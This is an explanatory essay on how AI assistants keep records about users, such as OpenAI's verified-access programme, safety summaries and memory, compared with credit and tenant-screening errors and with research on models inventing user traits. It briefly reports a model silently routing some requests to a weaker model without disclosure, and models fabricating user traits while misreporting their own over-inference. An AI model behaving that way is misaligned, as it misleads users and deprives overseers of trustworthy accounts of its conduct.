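Some flags benefit the user. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI announced a pilot that lets people doing legitimate security work use its models with fewer interruptions. The programme is now called Daybreak. To join, an individual must have an eligible paid plan and a physical security key, and must pass an identity check. Approved users get fewer refusals from certain models, although some safeguards remain.

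Accounts can also lose this status. On its troubleshooting page for the programme, OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It writes, "This was our error," but doesn't explain whether the fault had let in people who did not qualify. Those who lost access had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it.

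Daybreak partly solves the problem of judging security work by the number of risky-looking requests, since OpenAI has reason to expect many from a verified tester. But it puts the burden on legitimate users to identify themselves to avoid suspicion. A hobbyist without a paid plan, or a researcher in a country where Daybreak isn't available, cannot earn the same trust however careful their work is.

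### Safety summaries

Safety summaries are more like case notes than flags. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), they note signs of acute distress or possible harmful intent, and they currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

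If a later request looks dangerous in light of a summary, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative. How a summary stops affecting a user is less clear than for the other two systems. The summaries expire, but when OpenAI announced them, it did not say exactly how long they last and described no way for a user to read, correct or delete one.

OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when the system should create a summary and how long the model should consider it. It also reported several internal evaluations:

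| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Long single conversations about suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 50% |
| Long single conversations about harm to others | Safe responses improved by 16% |
| Risk spread across conversations, harm to others | Safe responses improved by 52% |
| Risk spread across conversations, suicide and self-harm | Safe responses improved by 39% |
| Safety relevance of the summaries | 4.93 out of 5 on average |
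| Factuality of the summaries | 4.34 out of 5 on average |
| Everyday chats with and without summaries | No meaningful user preference |

The two scores for the summaries come from more than 4,000 evaluations. The results for risk spread across conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI does not give the success rates behind these gains or say whether the percentages are relative. A 52% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 91% if it is relative, or from 40% to 92% if it is in percentage points. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the earlier system must have failed at least a third of the harm-to-others tests on either reading. OpenAI designed the tests to be difficult, so this was not the failure rate in everyday use. The company had also trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully, and the results don't separate the effect of that training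 from the effect of the summaries.

The factuality score matters most to anyone who might be the subject of a summary, but very different sets of scores could produce an average of 4.34. About two thirds of the summaries could have scored 4 and the rest 5, which would suggest frequent small inaccuracies. If the scale starts at 1, about five in six could instead have been perfect and one in six could have received the lowest possible score. OpenAI doesn't give the distribution, explain what a score of 4 means or say who or what graded the summaries.

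The kind of error also matters. Getting the day of a conversation wrong would probably do no harm. It would be much worse if a user asked how to help a suicidal friend and the summary attributed the friend's suicidal thoughts to the user, because that would mislead ChatGPT about who is in danger. Both errors would lower a factuality score.

Even a factual note can mislead. "User asked which medicines are dangerous in overdose" could describe a person in crisis, a nurse or a crime novelist. A test of factuality would not catch the problem, because the sentence is true of all three. OpenAI has not published how many summaries concern users who were never at risk or a threat to anyone, so readers cannot tell how often the system flags the wrong people.

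The comparison of everyday chats addresses a different concern, that a summary might make unrelated answers worse. The result suggests that this is not a problem for topics like recipes and homework. It is less informative about the nurse, whose legitimate questions are close to the subject of the note, so they are the most likely to get a guarded answer.

### The case for remembering conduct

OpenAI justifies keeping these records by arguing that some dangers become apparent only when a system considers several conversations together. For example, a man might write that he wants a former colleague to suffer for getting him fired, then ask in a new chat a week later how to find out where someone lives. People ask the second question for many innocent reasons, so an assistant with no record of the first conversation would have no grounds for caution, however well it interpreted the new message.

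This argument is sound, and OpenAI's results give it some support, since its updated system did much better on tests of this situation. Similar reasoning applies to organised misuse. Anthropic (2026), a threat intelligence report published in September, describes people who used the company's services for projects including a network of fake dating apps and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic chose these cases for being notable rather than typical. Still, building a fraudulent dating app presumably takes many requests, and much of the code would look the same as an honest app's.

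Checks on single requests avoid the problem of reputation but can't detect such patterns, and they can also be opaque. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety documentation revealed that the system would silently pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that this caused a backlash among AI researchers and others, and that the company improved its transparency in response. Because the downgrade depended on the request, a researcher could get the full model back by asking about something else. A Codex user under account-level checks may not be able to restore full access that way.

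The need for some record doesn't justify every kind of record. The argument is strongest for safety summaries, because a life can be at stake and OpenAI limits the notes by subject and by time. It also supports looking at a user's recent biology requests when judging the next one. It is weaker for checking every request from a flagged account, since most of them will have nothing to do with the original concern. OpenAI could reply that a determined attacker will disguise requests as unrelated work, and that a short delay does little harm. That may justify a delay, but it would not justify permanently blocking an identifier on the same kind of evidence.

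These distinctions will matter more if such records are used in more areas. OpenAI has written that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Those methods could replace a count of risky-looking requests with a written description of what the user was trying to do. The description might clear a security tester whom the count would flag, but it would also give the system more opportunity to record something false about her.

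## Records attached to the wrong person

An accurate record can still do harm if it ends up in the wrong person's file. Credit agencies and tenant-screening companies run this risk because they get their records from others and have to work out whom each one describes. An assistant provider has the advantage of knowing which account each message came from, but it doesn't know who typed the message or whether it was about that person.

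### How reporting agencies match records to people

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator that supervises the big credit agencies, regards matching records to people as the central step in compiling a credit file. The CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) reports that each of the three big agencies had files on more than 200 million adults and received monthly updates on over 1.3 billion accounts. Each had built its own matching system, and none had an objective outside source to check its matches against.

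The identifying details in records are often inconsistent. *Consumer Reporting Agencies* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, gives several reasons. A woman may open one account as Kathy and another as Katherine, or change her name when she marries. A man may leave "junior" off an application. Lenders leave out details or mistype them, and court records rarely contain Social Security numbers.

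An agency therefore has to decide how closely records must match. If its rule is too strict, Kathy's car loan won't appear in Katherine's file, and if it is too loose, her file may pick up a stranger's debts. One agency told the GAO that when it has only a name and an address, the address must match exactly but the name can vary. That would match Rob with Robert, but it could mix up a father and son who share a name and a home.

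Loose matching produces mixed files, which combine information about two or more people. The National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice Redux* (2019) describes the case of Tammy Brown, a health-care worker in North Carolina who learned in 2014 that Equifax and Experian had mixed her records with those of a Tammy Brown in Indiana. The Indiana woman's bankruptcy was showing up in her reports. In a 2015 complaint, another person wrote that the agencies had put their whole credit history under a brother's name and Social Security number, "which means I don't exist in this country".

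The second case shows that a mismatch can cause two errors. The GAO points out that a debt recorded in the wrong person's file is also missing from the right person's file. The first person looks less reliable than they are, and the second may look more reliable than they are or have no recorded history.

### How much a birth date helps

Suppose that 40,000 people share a first and last name, and that their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. That number is realistic, since the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) cites a study that found some names, such as James Smith, that more than 30,000 Americans share. A search for the name alone returns all 40,000 people. Sixty years contain about 21,900 days, so a search for the name and a full birth date picked at random returns about two.

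The result is slightly worse for an actual applicant, because an average of 1.8 of the other 39,999 people share the applicant's birth date. A typical search would therefore find the applicant and about two strangers, and only about one applicant in six would be the only match.

A double matters only if there is something damaging to find about them. In the table, one in ten doubles is assumed to have a criminal record.

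| What must match | Strangers who fit, on average | Strangers with a record, on average | Applicants matched to at least one stranger's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 39,999 | About 4,000 | Practically all |
| Name and birth date, or the same day one year earlier or later | 5.5 | 0.55 | About 42% |
| Name and exact birth date | 1.8 | 0.18 | About 17% |

A full birth date removes nearly all the wrong candidates, but about one applicant in six would still be at risk of a false match. The true risk would probably be higher, because names go in and out of fashion, so people who share one tend to be of similar ages. A name and part of a Social Security number are not enough either. The last four digits have only 10,000 possible combinations, so about four strangers would match both. The National Consumer Law Center believes that credit agencies still accept partial matches on Social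 Security numbers.

Some groups face more of this risk because more of their members share a surname. According to census data cited by the CFPB, 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. Surnames are also more concentrated among Asian and Black Americans. A company could apply the same loose name-matching rule to every applicant and still attach more false records to people in these groups.

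### Tenant-screening companies that got it wrong

RealPage, a Texas company that sells screening reports to landlords, agreed in 2018 to pay $3 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case. The agency alleged that from at least January 2012 until September 2017, RealPage's software required an exact match only on the applicant's last name and accepted approximate matches on the other details.

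If Anthony Jones, born on 15 October 1967, applied for a flat, the FTC said, the software would match him to the criminal record of an Antonio or Antoinette Jones born on the same day, because their first names began with the same three letters. It would also match him to another Anthony Jones born exactly a year later if the middle name was the same or blank. According to the FTC, RealPage applied only limited filters to the results and didn't check their accuracy. Some reports wrongly suggested to landlords that an applicant was on a sex offender registry.

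RealPage disagreed with the allegations and said it settled to avoid the cost of litigation. It argued that the whole industry struggles to match common surnames to public records, because most courts don't provide Social Security or driver's licence numbers. The lack of these numbers does make matching difficult, but that is a reason to be more careful with the details courts do provide, and it doesn't explain why the software would treat Anthony and Antoinette as the same person.

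AppFolio, a Californian company that bought records from other companies and merged them into its own reports, paid $4.25 million in 2020. The FTC alleged that AppFolio had no reasonable procedure for checking whether the names and birth dates in those records matched the applicant's, and that it did not look for contradictions suggesting that a report described several people. Applicants complained, but according to the FTC, AppFolio did not fix its procedures.

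AppFolio (2020) admitted no wrongdoing and noted that it had changed its main supplier of public records around April 2019. The settlement did not compensate renters, which EPIC, a privacy group, criticised in *FTC Settlement Over Tenant Screening Algorithm Lacks Safeguards, Redress for Victims* (2020). Rohit Chopra, one of the five FTC commissioners, voted against the settlement.

In a larger case in 2023, TransUnion and its rental-screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million to compensate consumers. The FTC and the CFPB alleged that the subsidiary's reports listed a single eviction case several times, left out dismissals, and included sealed records. A tenant who had won their only eviction case could therefore appear to have faced several. These records could mislead even when they were attached to the right person, so better matching would not have helped.

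The most recent case combines the two problems. In July 2026 RentGrow, a Massachusetts company, agreed to pay $2.25 million over allegations that included duplicate eviction and criminal records. The FTC also alleged that RentGrow matched records to applicants using old addresses and middle names from a data supplier, but did not disclose that source to people who asked for it. Extra details make matching safer only if they are correct, and applicants can't correct a wrong address if they don't know the company is using it. The FTC lists the case as pending.

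All four cases ended in settlements or proposed settlements, so no court tested the allegations at trial. The FTC's announcements are good evidence of how such errors happen but weak evidence of how often, because they don't give the number of renters who received someone else's record.

### The rule against matching on names alone

The FCRA requires a reporting agency to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" about the subject of a report. It doesn't specify which details must match. Senator William Proxmire, the law's sponsor, described mistaken identity as one of the problems when he introduced the first version in 1968.

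In November 2021 the CFPB issued an advisory opinion that an agency breaks this rule if it matches records on first and last names alone. The CFPB reasoned that the risk of error was high, while checking another detail or leaving the record out was comparatively easy. If a source contains only names, the agency has to find further details elsewhere before it uses the record. The CFPB also stated that the opinion created no safe harbour, so an agency that adds a birth date may still break the rule.

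The CFPB withdrew the opinion on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB was still reviewing which documents to keep, so the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

The law did not change, and the opinion was not the only authority for this reading of it. In *Cortez v. Trans Union*, a federal appeals court had already ruled that TransUnion broke the accuracy rule by checking only a consumer's name against a government sanctions list, even though its own files showed the alert was about someone else. TransUnion kept using similar methods, which led to the Ramirez case. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) has published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court. An agency that returned to name-only matching would therefore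 still risk losing a lawsuit, although it would have less reason to expect the CFPB to object.

### How an assistant can mistake one person for another

An assistant provider's systems save each record under the logged-in account, so the provider doesn't need to work out which person named Anthony Jones it belongs to. But an entry such as "User likes Nirvana" can still describe the wrong person if several people share the account or if the user was talking about someone else.

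Families and couples share accounts and devices. Suppose Maya's teenage son uses her ChatGPT account for homework and late-night questions about dieting. ChatGPT's memory could record that Maya is interested in dieting when she isn't. OpenAI's age prediction, which considers topics and active hours, might classify her as a minor. If her son wrote that he was thinking of hurting himself, a safety summary could become part of her account. ChatGPT might then be guarded when Maya asks about medicines. It would also lack the warning if her son opened his own account, and that could be the more dangerous error. The GAO describes the same problem in credit files, where information can be added to the wrong person's file and missing from the right one.

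People who share an account may not expect the assistant to remember anything from one conversation to the next. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only for a single conversation. The sample is too small to estimate how common this belief is, but someone who holds it would see no harm in letting a friend use their account for one question.

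A stolen assistant account is harder for the software to recognise than most credit identity theft. Credit thieves often open a new account in the victim's name, and the address or phone number they give may not match the victim's file. Someone who takes over an assistant account writes from the victim's real login. If the thief used it to look for weaknesses in company servers, the resulting flag could slow the owner's work even after they regained control. A provider could look for an unfamiliar device or a sudden change of location, but the owner can cause the same signs by buying a new laptop or travelling.

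Misattribution can happen even when the account owner is the only user. Maya's brother might be behind on his rent, prompting her to ask what happens to a tenant who misses three payments. She has no reason to mention him, since the answer would be the same. A system that infers facts from her question alone could easily record the debt as hers, especially if it already has an entry about her rent.

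Pasted documents create a similar problem because they often use the first person. A landlord who wants help replying to a tenant might paste in a letter that says "I lost my job in March and can't pay." A human reader can tell from the greeting and signature that the tenant is speaking, but a memory system that sees only part of the message, or summarises it badly, could store the job loss as a fact about the landlord. An instruction to record only what the user said, like the one in the open-source assistant GAIA, might not prevent this, because the tenant's words arrived in the user's message.

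Fiction makes it even harder to distinguish the speaker from the subject. A role-play can continue for months, with the user speaking as a character who lies, steals or threatens people. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One user mixed conversations about daily life with a story that had several characters, and the software kept making one character a poor student again after the character's grades had improved. Another user had to correct a romantic backstory that the software had invented for a character. These errors stayed within the fiction, but they suggest that software can have trouble tracking which facts belong to which version of a story. It would need to do that well to keep a character's conduct out of the user's profile.

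In the same interviews, a participant who used the Chinese assistants Doubao and DeepSeek reported that the AI had put the participant's academic details into material about someone else, sometimes without first establishing whose information the material contained. The error happened when the assistant used the memory, which may itself have been accurate. For instance, if a student asked for help with a friend's application, the draft could include the student's own grades, and the friend might send it without noticing.

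This is one person's account, from eight interviews about memory, so it doesn't establish how often such errors occur. The participant reported unwelcome uses of memory "every three or four days", but that figure covers problems of every kind.

### Agents that serve several people

Some assistants work for a group, such as an agent in an office chat channel that keeps one memory for everyone. Like a credit agency, such an assistant has to match each record to the right person. Suppose one employee tells the agent that he is on a final warning for missing deadlines, and it saves "User has a history of missing deadlines". When a colleague later asks for help planning a project, the agent may find that note and allow her extra time for delays, and she would not know why. If she asked to see what the agent had stored, she might also learn about his warning.

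Instructions can spread in the same way. An employee who handles complaints might tell the agent to assume that customers are exaggerating. If the agent saved this as a general rule, it could treat a colleague's account of a genuine fault with suspicion. This could happen without an attack on the system if the memory omitted who gave the instruction, or if the software ignored that detail when searching for relevant notes.

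### Which remedies carry over

Better identifiers would help most with shared agents. The software could store the speaker's account name with every entry, keep each person's notes separate, and search only the notes that belong to the person asking. Code should enforce this separation, not just an instruction in the prompt. Separate profiles on a family account would also help if people remembered to switch between them. But when Maya asks a question for her brother, the identifier already correctly points to Maya, and more identifiers would not show whom the question is about.

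AppFolio allegedly failed to check for contradictions suggesting that one report described several people, and that check would be more useful here. A profile that describes its owner as both a 45-year-old accountant and a pupil preparing for school exams probably describes two people. The software could set the conflicting entries aside until the user explained them. The check would sometimes be wrong, because people change jobs, return to education and write stories, so it would be better to ask the user about a contradiction than to restrict the account.

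An assistant could also follow the CFPB's reasoning and leave out a record when it can't establish whom the record describes. For ordinary memory this does little harm, since the user may just have to repeat something. But strict rules also exclude true information. After a settlement with state attorneys general, the three big credit agencies agreed that from July 2017, public records in their reports must contain a name, an address, and a Social Security number or birth date. According to the National Consumer Law Center, stricter standards for public records removed more than 90% of lawsuit records and half of tax liens. Many of those records must have been accurate. Removing them probably helped borrowers on the whole, but an equally strict rule for safety summaries could discard a real warning that someone was in danger.

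Asking the user can resolve some of these cases. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions, called Reconsider, that tell a model to check, before using a memory, whose information it is and whether it is current, permitted and useful. They tested the instructions on 80 invented scenarios with five models. Two language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a much simpler prompt, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. The results for the GPT and Claude models were inconclusive.

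The comparison doesn't isolate the question of whose information it is, and the full instructions also included general advice on conversation. When Guo and colleagues removed only the parts about memory and compared the two versions on two of the models, the full version led by just 6 to 8 points. The extra caution could also make replies worse. In one scenario, a user mentioned "that thing" that was keeping them awake, and the history contained two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With the full instructions, Grok replied that it couldn't guess and left the user to explain. With the simpler prompt, it named both and asked which one the user meant, and both judges preferred that reply. A good question about whose debt or diagnosis a message concerns would probably also offer the likely answers. The assistant would have to ask it before the system saved anything, whereas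 Reconsider works on memories that already exist.

Identity checks are the remedy most likely to give false confidence. A physical security key, which OpenAI requires in its programme for security professionals, makes an account harder to steal. But it can't show who is using the account after the owner has logged in, or whether a request for attack code is for client work or a crime. In the family example, Maya could correct the mistaken age category by sending a selfie to Persona, but her son would then get the adult version the next time he used her account.

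## How often the entries are wrong

A record can reach the right account and still be false, incomplete or unfair to the person it describes. How often this happens depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Before 2012, estimates for US credit reports ranged from 0.24% to 79%. The low figure, from a study for the credit industry, was the estimated share of refused applicants who were refused because of an error. The high figure, from a consumer group, was the share of reports with any kind of mistake.

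### What the 2012 study counted

Both figures appear in the Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012), which presents a much more careful study that Congress ordered in 2003. The researchers drew people at random from the files of the three big credit agencies. They sent more invitations to people with low credit scores, and offered them more money, because few of them had responded in two pilot studies. In total, 1,001 people took part and reviewed 2,968 reports.

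Each participant went through the reports by phone with a trained associate, who could explain entries that only looked wrong, such as a loan under an unfamiliar company name. If an entry still seemed false and was of a kind that affects credit scores, the error was classed as "potentially material". The associate then wrote a dispute letter for the participant to send. At least eight weeks later, the team obtained new reports to see what the agencies had changed. FICO, the company behind the most widely used score, applied those changes to a copy of the original report and recalculated the score. This kept unrelated events, such as a newly paid balance, out of the comparison.

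| Result | Share of the 1,001 people | Share of the 2,968 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially material error found | 26% | 19% |
| Agency changed something after a dispute | 21% | 13% |
| Score changed | 13% | 7% |
| Score moved into a better risk tier | 5.2% | 2.2% |

The 26% is the figure for how many people, given expert help, would find something worth disputing. Some of them were presumably mistaken.

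The usual figure for how many people have an error in their credit reports is 21%. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) was still citing it in June 2026 as the share with a "verified error". "Verified" is a little too strong, because if a lender does not confirm a disputed entry in time, the agency has to change or delete it, even if it was true. Counting only people who got every disputed entry changed gives 9.7%. But the true figure could also be higher than 21%, because another 5.6% of participants disputed entries and got nothing changed, and the study could not establish who was right. The FTC followed up on the unresolved disputes in 2015.

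The last two rows matter more for claims about harm, because a false balance on one of a dozen accounts may not change the score. For over half of the people whose scores did change, the largest change was less than 20 points. According to the FTC, about one person in 20 had a score change by more than 25 points, and one in 250 by more than 100. The 5.2% are the 52 people who moved into a tier where a lender might offer them a cheaper car loan.

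The error rate also depends on whether it counts people or reports. A handout posted by the Utah Legislature uses the 2.2% figure to state that "97.8% of all credit reports are materially accurate". But lenders often combine a borrower's three reports, so one bad report can be enough to make a loan more expensive. The 97.8% also includes 334 reports that the agencies corrected without any change of tier.

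Only 3.9% of the people invited took part. They resembled the others on most measures of credit but had more than twice as many accounts already under dispute. This suggests that people with a grievance were more likely to join, which would raise the measured error rates. Because participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them, the study can't show how often a report makes someone look better than they are.

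### Later figures on credit reports

Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024) found that 44% of volunteers who checked their credit reports saw at least one error. That figure isn't directly comparable with the FTC's 26% from 2012, because it includes mistakes in personal information, such as a misspelled name, which the FTC did not count as material. The 27% who reported an error about a debt is a closer comparison, but still a loose one, because the volunteers judged their reports alone. Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think* adds that the survey "was not nationally representative" and that only 3,200 of the 4,300 people asked could get their reports.

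Complaints are a worse guide to the error rate. The National Consumer Law Center counts 5 million against the three big credit agencies in 2025, but Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* points out that credit-repair businesses are flooding the agencies with disputes. ProPublica reported in 2026 that TransUnion and Experian now grant relief on far fewer complaints. Because the 2012 study treated an agency's correction as the test of an error, repeating it today could find a lower error rate even if the reports were no more accurate.

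### Eviction records without an outcome

Another weakness, specific to court records, is that an entry can be true but leave out what happened later. Porton, Gromis and Desmond (2021), in *Inaccuracies in Eviction Records*, examined over 3.6 million court records from 12 US states. On average, 22% were unclear about how the case ended or gave a false picture of the tenant's history.

The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *New Research Shows Eviction Record Inaccuracies Can Skew Eviction Rates* (2020) describes four kinds of problem in eviction records. Unresolved cases have no outcome, opaque cases have an outcome that nobody can interpret, duplicates are the same case entered twice, and serial cases are repeated filings by a landlord against the same tenant at the same address. The share of problem records ranged from 7.4% in Connecticut to 46.6% in South Carolina, where serial cases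 alone made up 43% of all records.

It is debatable whether serial cases count as inaccurate, because each filing probably did happen. They mislead by giving the impression that the tenant has lost several homes. Anyone who thinks a landlord should know about repeated filings will find the 22% too high. Still, the impression can be badly wrong. After Porton and colleagues adjusted for all four problems, South Carolina's eviction rate fell from 21.3% to 11.5%.

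Eviction records can mislead landlords when they leave out how a case ended. Filing a case creates a public record, even if the tenant later wins. In Cook County, Illinois, 39% of 105,272 cases did not end in eviction, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Limiting Public Access to Eviction Records* (2025). A screening company then copies the court's index. Screeners often take only the two parties' names and the address, and leave out the outcome, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *Data Brokers May Report COVID-19–Related Evictions for Years* (2020). Eviction Lab's *The Scarlet E* notes that some screening reports include cases that the renter brought against the landlord. The next landlord sees a court case with the applicant's name on it and has to guess the details.

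In Washington, D.C., in 2018, 69% of eviction filings for unpaid rent ended in dismissal and 5.5% in the tenant's forced removal, according to Shelterforce's *Tenant Screening Companies Profit From Eviction Records, Driving Housing Insecurity* (2022). A landlord who assumed that a filing meant an eviction would have been wrong about 19 times in 20. A filing is still some evidence of late payment, since some of those tenants had presumably fallen behind and paid before the hearing, but it doesn't distinguish them from tenants who never owed anything.

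An account flag can mislead in the same way. A classifier marks a request as risky when it arrives, much as a court opens a file when the landlord pays the fee. If a reviewer later decides that the request was harmless, but the account's count of risky requests stays the same, the record still includes the flag but not the reviewer's decision.

### Accurate files that predict badly

Even a file with no false or missing entries can support worse decisions about some people than about others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) used anonymised TransUnion data on 50 million people to test how well a common credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted serious late payment in the two years after a mortgage application. Rejected applicants had no mortgage to fall behind on, so the study tracked their other debts, such as car loans and credit cards.

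Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. A coin toss would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

One possible cause of the gap was that the scoring model had learned mostly from the majority group. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models, with up to 219 variables from the credit file. They trained a separate model for each group, then gave the smaller groups more weight, but the gap hardly changed. Differences in the files explained about half of it. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, short histories or past defaults, and a model can learn little about a person from one credit card. The rest of the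 gap was mainly in files without a default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report missed payments differently for different groups, or that default may be harder to predict for some people.

In a simulated mortgage market, giving every group equally precise scores cut the gap in approval rates by about half. This estimate assumes, among other things, that errors in the scores follow a bell curve, and the researchers had to infer race from names and addresses. The finding about thin files depends on fewer assumptions. It also suggests that the problem sustains itself, because an applicant who can't get a loan can't build the history that would make the next decision more accurate.

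An assistant with a new user has the thinnest file of all, and nothing obliges it to stop at what the file supports.

### Traits that language models invent

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested what language models claim about users when given little information about them. They assembled 150 fictional users, each with 15 attributes, and showed the models only three remarks from each. One user, Alex, works as a software engineer at a start-up in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then had six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for Alex or describing Alex's home.

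Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, generated 143,616 claims about these users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified each one. A "grounded" claim repeats what the user said, for example that Alex enjoys climbing. A "reasonable" claim adds one common-sense inference. A "stereotype" relies on what such people are usually like, for example that a software engineer has a modern, functional flat. A "fabricated" claim has no basis, for example that Alex is looking for a partner with a passion for adventure. Sun and colleagues count stereotypes and fabrications as over-inference. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing Opus 4.7's answers, and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

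On average, 42% of a model's claims were over-inferences, and about three quarters of those were fabrications. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had the highest, at 48.7%. The rate varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
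| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a $100 birthday present | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

These figures don't measure how often stored profiles are wrong. A model can only describe a home it has never seen by making something up, and the researchers also told the models to be "specific and personalized". The judge could count a claim as over-inference even if it was true of the fictional user or implied by the request. For instance, the judge would mark down the claim that someone who wants a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three remarks, the judge found 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect.

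Real memory entries are also better supported. Dash and colleagues rated about 9% of ChatGPT's saved entries as weakly supported or unsupported. This is a fairer comparison than their 84% grounding figure, which is based on shared words.

The 42% could still affect a profile indirectly. Suppose Alex asks for a letter of recommendation and the model writes that Alex mentored junior colleagues. The letter becomes part of the chat history, and a background process that reads old chats to update the profile might store the mentoring as a fact unless it tracks who wrote what.

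Checking the claims against the truth would not reliably catch over-inference. It was more common for users who fitted a stereotype (44.8%) than for users who defied one (37.0%). A guess about a typical person is more likely to be right by luck, so the person may see nothing to correct, and the guessing goes unnoticed until the system profiles someone less typical.

### Why a model's own confidence misleads

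Having a model check its claims before saving them may not be a reliable safeguard. Sun and colleagues had each model label the claims in its own answers, using the same four categories. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, compared with 48.7% by the judge's count. Kimi K2.5 overestimated its rate, at 58.2% compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the twelve models, those that labeled fewer of their own claims as over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

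That correlation is uncertain. With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Much of the correlation comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, two of the weaker models. Without them, it shrinks to about −0.33 in the paper's figures. The safer conclusion is that models differ in how strictly they label claims, so a low count of claims labeled doubtful is a poor guide to how many are doubtful. The evidence is too weak to conclude that a confident model is a worse one.

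The labels were more useful within a single model, where answers the model rated as containing more over-inference tended to contain more by the judge's count. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and eight of the twelve reached at least 0.75. A provider could therefore use a model's labels to decide which entries a person should check first, but if a model flags no entries, that is not evidence that the profile is sound.

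A small pilot came closest to testing a real memory system. The models kept a profile of a fictional user over eight rounds of conversation, with instructions to remove an entry only if a new message directly contradicted it. By the last round, GPT-5.5's profiles averaged 125 inferred attributes. One profile listed an "urban professional lifestyle", and the entry remained after the user described a first pleasure trip to a big city. Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. The totals mean little, because the pilot had only two users and the instructions favoured keeping entries, but the models also kept contradicted entries that the instructions allowed them to delete.

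### Good recall and fair judgment

Most tests of assistant memory measure whether a system can find and use what it has stored. A recent example, from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), follows 20 simulated users through 500 sessions of everyday tasks and office work. Later requests leave out details the user gave earlier, so the assistant has to remember them. Some sessions test memory directly, measuring recall (the share of the relevant facts that the system finds) and precision (the share of what it retrieves that is relevant). Using its built-in memory, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, scored 35% on recall and 55% on precision, and completed 20.6% of all sessions.

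Those scores leave a lot of room for improvement, but even a perfect score would not show that a profile is fair. Qin and colleagues could mark the answers because they had created each user's history and knew, for instance, which meal preference was current. There is no comparable way to mark a judgment that Maya is bad with money. Suppose her profile correctly records her late rent, her question about merging debts and her plan to buy a car on credit. A system that finds all three facts gets full marks for recall, whether it then treats her as unreliable or as someone getting through a hard year sensibly. Better recall might even make the harsher judgment more common, since it would bring more old remarks into each new conversation.

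*The Personalization Mirage* comes closer to the question because it examines whether the evidence supports a claim, but it doesn't examine whether the system would say the same of someone else on the same evidence. A tester could check this by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as Maya's name or neighbourhood, and seeing whether the judgment changed. A tester could also apply Blattner and Nelson's method to assistants, comparing how often the system's predictions come true for people with long histories and for people with short ones.

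### When most flagged accounts are innocent

In the invented example of age prediction, a third of the flagged accounts belonged to adults. Misuse is probably much rarer than being under 18, so even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts and 1 in 1,000 is misused. Its detector catches 95% of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

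Of 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 are misused, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 honest accounts, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 flagged accounts, 950 are misused, or about 9%. In general, the proportion of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of accounts that are misused, *s* is the share of misused accounts that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of honest accounts that it flags.

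| Version of the example | Misused accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Detector catches every misused account | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
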